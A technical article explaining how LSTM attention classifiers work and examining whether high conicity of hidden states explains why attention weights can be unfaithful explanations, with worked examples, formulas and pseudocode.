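# Conicity of LSTM hidden states and the reliability of attention as an explanation

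## How an LSTM with attention makes a prediction, and how attention came to be read as an explanation

In the 2010s, many programs that classified texts or answered questions about them combined a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads one word at a time, with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight. People began to read these weights as an explanation of the program's answer. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argued that the weights are a poor guide to why the program gave its answer because the vectors inside such an LSTM tend to have high conicity, a measure of how closely a set of vectors gathers around a single direction.

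Their models were small, with a single LSTM layer and vectors of 128 or 256 numbers. Text processing has since moved largely to transformers, which lack the LSTM's word-by-word recurrence, so the LSTM results are evidence about earlier models.

### From words to hidden states

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to turn each word into a list of numbers, called its word embedding. Mohankumar and colleagues used 300 numbers per word for most of their datasets and started from embeddings that other researchers had trained. Words with related meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. But a word's embedding of this kind is the same in every context. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) gives the example of "apple", which has the same embedding in a sentence about health as in one about a new iPad.

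The LSTM encoder turns a sequence of embeddings $x_1, x_2, \dots$ into a sequence of vectors that reflect the preceding words. After each word it outputs a hidden state $h_t$, and it carries an internal memory, the cell state $c_t$, from one word to the next. Three gates control the memory. Each gate is a vector of multipliers between 0 and 1.

| Equation | Reading |
|---|---|
| $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$ | The forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays. |
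| $i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$ | The input gate sets how much new material enters. |
| $o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$ | The output gate sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. |
| $\hat{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$ | This is the new material, computed from the current word and the last hidden state. |
| $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \hat{c}_t$ | The new memory is part old memory, part new material. |
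| $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ | The hidden state is a filtered view of the memory. |

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every entry of a hidden state therefore lies between −1 and 1.

The fifth line is what makes an LSTM an LSTM. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, a forget gate stuck at 1 and an input gate stuck at 0 would pass the memory on unchanged for ever. With gates near those values, the memory after one word looks much like the memory after the next. The original design of the 1990s had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, altered the architecture one feature at a time on speech, handwriting and music tasks, and found the forget gate and the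 final $\tanh$ to be its most critical parts. (Their "vanilla LSTM" has extra connections from the cell to the gates. In the attention literature, and from here on, a vanilla LSTM is an ordinary LSTM with attention, trained only on its task.)

Some models use a bidirectional LSTM, which runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards and joins their hidden states at each word. This lets $h_t$ draw on the whole text, rather than only the text up to word $t$ as in a one-directional LSTM.

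### From hidden states to a prediction

Attention comes from machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and translated from that. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector limited translation quality, so they kept all the hidden states and let the model compute a new weighted average of them for each word it produced. For English-to-French models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

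A text classifier needs only one such average per text. With the additive attention that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, the classifier works in four steps.

1. A small network gives each hidden state a score, $\tilde{\alpha}_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + b)$.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, $\alpha_t = e^{\tilde{\alpha}_t} / \sum_k e^{\tilde{\alpha}_k}$, which are positive and sum to 1.
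3. The weighted average of the hidden states gives the context vector, $c_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ (no relation to the cell state, despite the letter).
4. The output layer turns the context vector into a probability for each label, $\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o c_\alpha)$.

The output layer receives only the context vector, so the attention weights can affect the prediction only by changing that vector.

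Take the sentence "The acting was wonderful." with invented scores:

| | The | acting | was | wonderful | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.039 | 0.105 | 0.039 | 0.778 | 0.039 |

The fourth hidden state makes up 78% of the context vector, and suppose the output layer then gives "positive" a probability of 0.95.

For tasks with two texts, the attention score has one more term. In question answering, a second LSTM reads the question, and its last hidden state $h^q_n$ serves as a query. The score becomes $v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 h^q_n + b)$, so the model can attend to different parts of the same passage for different questions. In Mohankumar and colleagues' equations, the question affects the answer only through the attention weights, so if the weights made no difference, the model would give the same answer to every question about a passage.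 A classifier that reads a single text does not need the weights in this way, because the hidden states already contain all the information it needs, and an unweighted average of them may work nearly as well.

### Reading the weights

An attention heatmap shades each word by its weight. In the example, "wonderful" would be dark and the other words pale, and a reader would conclude that the model classified the sentence as positive because of "wonderful".

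That conclusion assumes that the fourth hidden state represents the fourth word alone, but the LSTM produces that state after reading all of "The acting was wonderful". It also assumes that a hidden state with a large weight in the average has a large influence on the output. However, the more similar two hidden states are, the less swapping their weights changes the average.

Researchers have read attention weights as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as grids of grey squares to show which source words the model treated as more important for each translated word. The weights made linguistic sense. For example, when the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, where the noun comes first, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further along. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel,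 Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) trained an LSTM to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and said its attention weights showed that it reasoned over pairs of words and phrases.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, applied the idea to reviews, using a simpler relative of the LSTM. They wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision, and their heatmaps highlighted "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". They also found that the weight on "good" was mostly low in one-star reviews and rose with the number of stars. This is decent evidence that the weights respond sensibly to context, but it doesn't show whether different weights would have changed the prediction.

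Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, summed up the prevailing view with a line from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The original sentence adds the qualification that this holds at least for tasks such as translation or summarization, where parts of the output line up with parts of the input. Sentiment classification has no such alignment, and much of the later trouble with reading attention as an explanation arose there.

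### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two separate qualities that an explanation such as a heatmap can have. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasons that the model never used.

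Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Annotators who prefer one heatmap to another are therefore judging plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires interventions on the model, such as erasing the words that a heatmap marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. Even these tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that researchers can still assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results across tasks and models.

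Mohankumar and colleagues' working definition is that attention weights are faithful if a higher weight implies a greater impact on the prediction. According to Jain and Wallace, faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and a different set of weights should produce a different prediction. The second requirement is debatable, since a model might have several sufficient grounds for the same prediction. For example, it would classify a review containing both "dreadful" and "a waste of time" as negative from either phrase alone. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs.

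### The measures

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths: $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Total variation distance (TVD) measures the difference between two sets of output probabilities. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$, and runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap. If shuffling the attention weights changes a binary classifier's predicted probability of "positive" from 95% to 80%, the TVD is 0.15.

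Gradient attribution scores a word by how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the word's embedding. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) took the derivative of the class score with respect to each number in the embedding and used its absolute value. To get one score per word, researchers either take the length of the vector of derivatives, or multiply each derivative by the matching embedding entry and add up the products, as *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes. On "I hate the movie", all three networks Li and colleagues tried gave "hate" a high score. But on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network's gradients misleadingly emphasized only the second clause, even though the network correctly rated the sentence very negative.

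A gradient can also vanish where a word plainly matters, because the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for text, embeddings of all zeros), moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

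$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. In the flat-function example, the input gets the full score of 1.

Neither method is a gold standard. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradient scores are not enough to interpret a model. They also compute these scores with the attention weights held fixed, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights. Poor agreement between attention and gradients therefore shows that at least one is inaccurate, but not which one.

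### The datasets

Most of the experiments use the same datasets. Each example is a single text in the first eight datasets in the table and a pair of texts in the last four.

| Dataset | What the model reads | What it must decide | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Sentences from movie reviews | Positive or negative | 19 |
| IMDB | Whole movie reviews | Positive or negative | 179 |
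| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | Positive or negative | 152 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | Positive or negative | 92 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to online discussion groups | Baseball or hockey | 115 |
| Tweets | Twitter posts | Whether the post reports a bad reaction to a drug | 20 |
| Anemia | Hospital discharge summaries | Acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 |
| Diabetes | Hospital discharge summaries | Whether the record has the code for diabetes | 1,858 |
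| SNLI | Two sentences | Whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | 14 |
| QQP | Two questions from the website Quora | Whether they ask the same thing | one question each |
| bAbI (tasks 1, 2, 3) | A toy story and a question | The answer, which takes one, two or three facts from the story | 8, 67, 421 |
| CNN | A news article and a sentence with a gap | Which name in the article fills the gap | 761 |

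The lengths come from Jain and Wallace, except those for Yelp and Amazon, which describe the versions that Yang and colleagues used. For text pairs, the length is that of the text the attention weights cover. Length matters because an average over 2,000 hidden states may behave quite differently from an average over 14. The datasets also differ in size, with only 1,426 training texts in Jain and Wallace's version of 20 Newsgroups, compared with 25,000 for IMDB.

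### The puzzle of 2019

By 2019, experiments had cast doubt on reading attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained models among the words and found that the output often barely changed. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero and rescaled the rest, and found that removing even the largest weight often left the decision unchanged. But the weights seemed more reliable as explanations when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, suggesting that the hidden states were a likely source of the problem. A year later, Mohankumar and colleagues reasoned that if all the hidden states in a text point in nearly the same direction, almost any set of weights will give a similar average. They proposed high conicity as "one of the potential reasons" why attention can fail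 to be faithful.

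## How conicity is defined and computed

Conicity compares each vector in a set with the average of the set. For vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ the average is $\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i v_i$, and the alignment to mean (ATM) of one vector is its cosine similarity with that average:

$$\mathrm{ATM}(v_i) = \cos(v_i, \mu) = \frac{v_i \cdot \mu}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}$$

Conicity is the average ATM:

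$$\mathrm{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ATM}(v_i)$$

Mohankumar and colleagues apply the measure to the set of hidden states an LSTM produces for one text, so $m$ is the number of words in the text. They then average the result over the texts in a dataset. A value near 1 means the hidden states all point in nearly the same direction and form a narrow cone with its tip at the origin.

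Take three vectors in the plane: (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their mean is (0.8, 0.467), which has length 0.926.

| Vector | Dot product with the mean | ATM |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.800 | 0.864 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.920 | 0.993 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.853 | 0.921 |

The average of the last column is 0.926, so that is the conicity of the set.

### The origin in knowledge graphs

Mimno and Thompson (2017) used a forerunner of this measure in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*. They studied word embeddings trained by distinguishing a word's real neighbours in a text from randomly drawn words, called negative samples. They took the dot product of each of 400 word vectors with the mean of those vectors, and every product was large and positive. The vectors were bunched in a narrow cone, and training with more negative samples aligned them more strongly with the mean.

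Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, replaced the dot product with the cosine and introduced the terms ATM and conicity. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Bill de Blasio, mayorOf, New York City). Embedding methods assign a vector to each entity and each relation, then score how likely a triple is to be true. Chandrahas and colleagues compared six methods of two types:

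- Additive methods (TransE, TransR, STransE) treat a relation as a step from one entity to another. TransE gives a triple a high score when $h + r$ lies close to $t$, where $h$ and $t$ are the two entities and $r$ is the relation.
- Multiplicative methods (DistMult, HolE, ComplEx) multiply the vectors. DistMult's score is $\sum_k h_k r_k t_k$.

Entity vectors from the multiplicative methods all had positive ATMs and high conicity, while those from the additive methods had ATMs of both signs and low conicity. Chandrahas and colleagues point out that a multiplicative score can rise either because the vectors align or because they grow longer. Alignment doesn't raise the score in the same way in TransE, because $h - t$ cancels any component that all entity vectors share. In the multiplicative methods, the conicity of entity vectors rose with the number of negative samples, as Mimno and Thompson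 had seen for words, and fell as the number of dimensions increased.

They also looked for a link between conicity and performance, measured by how often the correct entity was among a method's top ten guesses. Among multiplicative methods trained with the same number of negative samples, those with lower conicity did better. Neither the additive methods nor the relation vectors showed a relationship. The comparison covered three methods under a few settings, and its result has not generalized well. Bastos, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Persistent Homology provide an efficient alternative for Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods?*, compared conicity with the same top-ten score across seven methods and found correlations of −0.20, 0.36, −0.12 and −0.51 on four datasets. With seven methods, correlations of that size could easily be chance, so conicity is better treated as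 a description of geometry than as a sign of quality. Researchers have still tried to lower it. *DsMtGCN* (2023) describes a knowledge-graph method that includes conicity in its training constraints to make entities easier to tell apart.

### The ADEM diagnosis

Conicity entered language research through work on ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model), a neural network trained on human ratings to score dialogue replies from 1 to 5. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that it gave almost every reply a middling score. Replies that people had rated highly averaged 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34, and reversing their word order left the average unchanged. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" outscored the real one in 87% of cases.

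Sai and colleagues traced the problem to ADEM's scoring formula, which multiplies the reply's vector by vectors for the context and a reference reply. This makes ADEM a multiplicative model, so they expected high conicity, and they measured a conicity of 0.59 over the vectors of 200,000 Twitter replies.

The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. For a given context and reference, ADEM's score has the form $a \cdot \hat{r} - b$, where $\hat{r}$ is the reply's vector. The component that all replies share adds the same amount to every score, so only the differences between reply vectors can separate good replies from bad ones. But those differences need not be small at a conicity of 0.59, which corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees from the mean. A larger $a$ would also magnify them. Sai and colleagues did not train a version with lower conicity to see whether its scores spread out.

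Their text defines conicity with cosines, but their printed formula for ATM is a plain dot product, which changes with the lengths of the vectors and can exceed 1. This slip matters to anyone reusing their code or formulas. Mohankumar and colleagues, who share a co-author with the ADEM study, cite both earlier papers and use the cosine.

### What a given value means

Several useful properties follow from the definition by algebra. Suppose first that every vector has length 1. Then

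$$\mathrm{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{v_i \cdot \mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert} = \frac{\mu \cdot \mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert} = \lVert\mu\rVert,$$

so conicity is simply the length of the mean, as in the example, where both are 0.926. Vectors that agree add up to a long mean and vectors that disagree cancel out.

Squaring the mean's length gives every product $v_i \cdot v_j$, including each vector with itself. If $\bar{p}$ is the average cosine over all pairs of different vectors, then

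$$\mathrm{conicity}^2 = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\bar{p}.$$

The three pairwise cosines in the example are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, which average 0.787. The formula gives $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}(0.787) = 0.858$, and its square root is again 0.926.

The term $1/m$ appears because each vector is part of the mean it is compared with. Even unrelated vectors therefore have positive conicity. Mimno and Thompson noted that vectors can all have a positive dot product with their mean and still be perpendicular to one another. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length have a conicity of 0.71, and four have a conicity of 0.5.

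Random directions have an average pairwise cosine of about zero, so their conicity is about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Mohankumar and colleagues computed a baseline of this kind for each dataset, using vectors spread uniformly over all directions. It mostly matches the formula when $m$ is the average text length that Jain and Wallace give:

| Dataset | Average length in words | $1/\sqrt{m}$ | Reported baseline |
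|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 1 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| SST | 19 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Tweets | 20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Some baselines are a little higher than the formula gives. This is expected when text lengths vary, because short texts raise the average of $1/\sqrt{m}$ more than long texts lower it. bAbI 1 is the outlier, with a baseline of 0.19 that would fit stories of about 28 words. The two papers probably counted length differently or used different versions of the data.

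Because the baseline depends on length, the same conicity can mean different things in texts of different lengths. Random directions would give a conicity of 0.25 in a 16-word text. In a 2,000-word text, the same value implies an average pairwise cosine of 0.06, which is small but well above chance. The difference shrinks at higher values. A conicity of 0.7 implies an average pairwise cosine of 0.46 for 16 words and 0.49 for 2,000. The number of dimensions barely affects the baseline, so changes in the baseline do not explain why conicity fell with dimension in the knowledge-graph experiments.

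The term "narrow cone" can also be misleading. If all the vectors make the same angle with their mean, that angle is 46 degrees at a conicity of 0.7, and two typical vectors in a long text are about 60 degrees apart. For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance from the mean is $1 - \mathrm{conicity}^2$, so at a conicity of 0.7 about half of their squared length comes from the mean and half from their differences from it.

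Hidden states differ in length, and longer ones have more effect on the mean. For vectors of any length, conicity equals $\bar{u} \cdot \mu / \lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the vectors after rescaling each to length 1. Conicity therefore cannot exceed the length of $\bar{u}$, which is the conicity of the rescaled set. When lengths differ and conicity is positive, solving the formula above for $\bar{p}$ therefore gives a lower limit on the average pairwise cosine. For ADEM's replies, that limit is 0.35.

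A similar relation holds for single vectors. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024), a study of a model that turns images and captions into vectors, defines a vector's conformity as its average cosine with all the others. It reports that a quick estimate based on the mean correlates almost perfectly with the full calculation. This is expected for vectors of length 1, because a vector's ATM is an exact linear function of its average cosine with the rest.

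### What conicity leaves out

Conicity measures how strongly vectors share a direction. It does not measure how many dimensions they fill. For that, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a measure that subtracts the mean and then checks whether the remaining variation is equal in all directions. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the variances along the principal axes of the set in $n$ dimensions, their formula simplifies to

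$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{k - 1}{n - 1}, \qquad k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The quantity $k$ is an effective number of dimensions. IsoScore is 0 when the vectors vary along a single line and 1 when they vary equally in every direction.

The values below follow from the three definitions.

| Set of vectors | Conicity | Average pairwise cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
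| (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) | 0.926 | 0.787 | 0.02 |
| The same three, with (10, 10) added to each | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0), (10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 in four dimensions | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Five copies of (1, 0) and five of (−0.99, 0) | 0 | −0.11 | 0 |
| (−5, 0) and three copies of (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, adding (10, 10) to every vector in the set raises conicity almost to 1 but doesn't change the difference between any two of them. High conicity can thus come from a large shared offset while all the useful variation remains. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean from their narrow cone of word vectors, the correlation with human judgments of word similarity moved only from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another, so in practice the vectors' shared direction mattered very little for that task.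 Rudman and colleagues found that the mean vector of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, had entries ranging from −32 to 198, so a few large entries can dominate any cosine.

Conicity also does not measure differences in length. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a conicity of 1, but their weighted average is (1.9, 0) with 90% of the weight on the first and (9.1, 0) with 90% on the second.

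Opposite vectors cause a different problem. If a sequence contains equally many copies of $u$ and $-u$, its mean is zero and conicity is undefined. A small change to the vectors can make conicity defined, but its value depends on the change. Slightly shortening all copies of one vector, as in the fifth row, gives 0, while tilting both vectors upwards, to (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), gives 0.10. All of these vectors lie on or close to one line, yet two perpendicular vectors have a higher conicity of 0.71. Low conicity therefore does not show that hidden states point in many different directions.

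Conicity can be negative when the vectors differ in length. In the last row, the one long vector determines the direction of the mean, and the three short ones point the other way. Conicity can come close to −1 but cannot reach it, because at least one vector must have a positive cosine similarity with the mean.

The calculation also doesn't use word order. Suppose the hidden states have equal length and turn slowly through half a circle over a long text. Conicity will be about 0.64 however similar each state is to the next, and if the states turn through a full circle, their mean will be zero. An LSTM carries its memory from word to word, so neighbouring states may well be much more alike than conicity suggests.

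Conicity is an average, so it can hide outliers. Chandrahas and colleagues paired it with "vector spread", the variance of the ATMs, which is 0.003 in the three-vector example. A text in which most states are aligned and a few point elsewhere has a larger spread than a text with the same conicity in which all states are moderately aligned.

### Choosing between the measures

Rudman and colleagues argue that average cosine is not a valid measure of how evenly vectors fill a space. It passed only one of their six tests for such a measure, which requires the score to stay the same when the whole set is rotated. Subtracting the mean drives average cosine towards zero whatever the shape of the set, and it does not distinguish a round cloud of points from one stretched far along a single axis. Conicity has the same weakness, and it cannot be computed after centring because the mean is then zero.

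But this criticism applies only if conicity is meant to measure evenness. In *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins*, Herman (2026) makes this point about average pairwise cosine, a measure Herman uses for the strength of the common direction. That direction can greatly affect searches for similar texts. One of the fast, approximate search systems Herman studied returned only 14% of the results that an exact search would have found, and subtracting the mean from the vectors more than tripled that share.

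IsoScore would also be awkward for single texts. After centring, $m$ hidden states can vary in at most $m - 1$ dimensions, so the effective number of dimensions cannot exceed $m - 1$. For a 19-word sentence and hidden states of 256 numbers, IsoScore cannot exceed 17/255, or 0.07. Average pairwise cosine is better to report alongside conicity, because it removes the $1/m$ term and makes texts of different lengths comparable.

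Subtracting average pairwise cosine from conicity, however, gives misleading results. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the similarity of vectors within a sentence using "intra-sentence similarity", which has the same formula as conicity. To correct for the general tendency of a model's vectors to point the same way, Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between words drawn at random from different contexts. The definitions imply that this correction is too small. If vectors of equal length have an average cosine of 0.6 both within and across sentences, a ten-word sentence has a conicity of 0.8. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.2, although the sentence's words are no more alike than random ones. Converting conicity to average pairwise cosine before subtracting would correctly give zero.

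### Computing conicity

The pseudocode below computes conicity for one text.

```
function conicity(H, mask):
    # H: one vector per position
    # mask[t] is 1 for a real word, 0 for padding
    V = [H[t] for each t if mask[t] == 1 and length(H[t]) > 1e-12]
    m = size(V)
    if m == 0:
        return undefined

    mu = sum(V) / m
    typical = sum(length(v) for v in V) / m
    if length(mu) < 1e-6 * typical:
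        return undefined

    total = 0
    for v in V:
        total = total + dot(v, mu) / (length(v) * length(mu))
    return total / m
```

The mask matters because programs usually process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones with extra tokens. If the padded positions contain zeros and the code counts their cosine as 0, padding a 10-word text to 40 positions cuts its conicity to a quarter, for example from 0.7 to 0.175. If the LSTM instead keeps running over the padding, it may produce many nearly identical states, which would raise conicity.

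The check for a near-zero mean vector compares its length with the typical length of the vectors, since a suitable fixed threshold would depend on their scale. Returning "undefined" is better than returning 0, which would look like low similarity. Some code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this returns 0 for the undefined case without warning. A one-word text always has a conicity of 1, so very short texts need separate treatment or a conversion to average pairwise cosine, which requires at least two words.

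The function should run on each text separately, and the results should then be averaged over texts. Pooling the words of many texts would instead measure how similar the model's vectors are in general. Published values can come from different kinds of sets. For example, *Rotate2Think* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2026) reports an average conicity of about 0.93 for recent language models, but each of its vectors is an average over a whole prompt or a whole stretch of reasoning, and the set covers many problems. Averaging smooths out the differences between words before conicity is measured, so that figure cannot be compared with the conicity of hidden states within a sentence.

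## Why similar hidden states should make attention weights interchangeable, and where the argument has gaps

Mohankumar and colleagues explain the 2019 results with geometry. Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so the context vector is a weighted average of the hidden states (a convex combination) and always lies inside the region they enclose. This region is called the convex hull, the term Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) use in *How does Attention Affect the Model?* It is a line segment for two states and a triangle for three.

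If the hidden states lie in a narrow cone, so does their convex hull, which contains every context vector that attention could produce. Mohankumar and colleagues infer that very different weights would give similar context vectors, which could lead to nearly the same output. A high weight on a word would then be poor evidence that the word led to the prediction.

If hidden states are similar, different attention weights should produce similar context vectors, and similar context vectors should produce similar outputs. Both steps require conditions that high conicity does not guarantee.

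### From hidden states to context vectors

Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be two sets of attention weights for the same text. Each set sums to 1, so the changes $\alpha_t - \beta_t$ sum to 0, and subtracting the mean state $\mu$ from every hidden state makes no difference to the result:

$$c_\alpha - c_\beta = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \beta_t)\,h_t = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \beta_t)(h_t - \mu)$$

Whatever all the states have in common cancels, leaving only their deviations from the mean. Since the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths,

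$$\lVert c_\alpha - c_\beta \rVert \le 2\,\mathrm{TVD}(\alpha,\beta)\,\max_t \lVert h_t - \mu \rVert.$$

Here TVD is the earlier formula applied to attention weights instead of output probabilities. It equals the share of the total weight that moves from some words to others. If 80% of the weight moves and every hidden state is within 0.1 of the mean, the context vector moves by at most 0.16.

So the first step is sound when every hidden state is close to the mean, but at a conicity of 0.7 they are not all that close. If the hidden states have length 1, their mean has length 0.7, and at least one state is 0.71 or more away from it. Two typical states in a long text are about 60 degrees apart, which is a distance of 1, so moving all the attention weight from one to the other moves the context vector by the full length of a hidden state. The typical distance from the mean falls to 0.1 only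 when conicity reaches 0.995.

Conicity can be very high even when one hidden state differs sharply from the rest. Suppose that 99 of a text's 100 hidden states are (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1). Conicity is 0.99. If attention puts 90% of the weight on the exceptional state and spreads the rest evenly, the context vector is (0.1, 0.9), and randomly shuffling the weights moves it almost to (1, 0) 99% of the time. A long review with one decisive word might look like this, and attention is meant to give such a word most of the weight.

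### From context vectors to outputs

With two labels, the output depends only on the logit $z = w \cdot c$, where $w$ is the difference between the output layer's weights for the two labels. A logit of 0 gives each label a probability of 50%, and a large positive logit gives "positive" a probability near 100%. Two sets of attention weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, produce logits that differ by $w \cdot (c_\alpha - c_\beta)$. A long $w$ can therefore turn a small difference between context vectors into a large difference in output, while a difference perpendicular to $w$ has no effect.

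The table shows a two-word text with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, before and after swapping them.

| Hidden states | Conicity | Logit | Probability of "positive" | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.995 | 5 × second coordinate | 98% | 2% |
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.995 | ½ × first coordinate | 99% | 99% |
| (1, 5) and (1, −5) | 0.196 | second coordinate | 98% | 2% |
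| (1, 5) and (1, −5) | 0.196 | 3 × first coordinate | 95% | 95% |

High conicity is neither sufficient nor necessary for attention weights to be interchangeable. In the first row, the swap moves the context vector only from (10, 0.8) to (10, −0.8), but the prediction flips. In the last row, the swap moves the context vector farther, from (1, 4) to (1, −4), and the prediction doesn't change.

The flip in the first row can also occur with values an LSTM can output. Every entry of a hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so a 10 is impossible, but two hidden states of 256 numbers could both have 0.5 in the same 128 entries, with the other 128 all 0.05 in one state and all −0.05 in the other. Conicity is again 0.995. An output weight of 0.78 on each of the 128 entries that differ is enough to reproduce the flip from 98% to 2%, because the small differences add up.

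How much a shuffle of the attention weights changes the output probability also depends on how confident the model already is. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 3.6 to 4.6 moves it only from 97% to 99%. A very confident model may therefore give nearly the same probability after a shuffle even if the shuffle changes the logit considerably.

### One logit for each word

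Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rearranged the output calculation in a way that shows what the argument really needs. The logit of a weighted average is the weighted average of the logits:

$$z = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t, \qquad z_t = w \cdot h_t$$

The per-word logit $z_t$ is the logit the model would produce if all the attention were on word $t$. The output layer's bias can be included in each $z_t$ because the attention weights sum to 1. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) uses the same decomposition and calls $z_t$ a polarity score.

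Changing the attention weights from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ changes the logit by at most $\mathrm{TVD}(\alpha,\beta)$ times the gap between the largest and smallest per-word logits. Every set of weights gives the same output if and only if the per-word logits are all equal. In the table, these logits are 5 and −5 in the two rows where the prediction flips, and equal in the other two. With more than two labels, the same calculation applies to each pair of labels.

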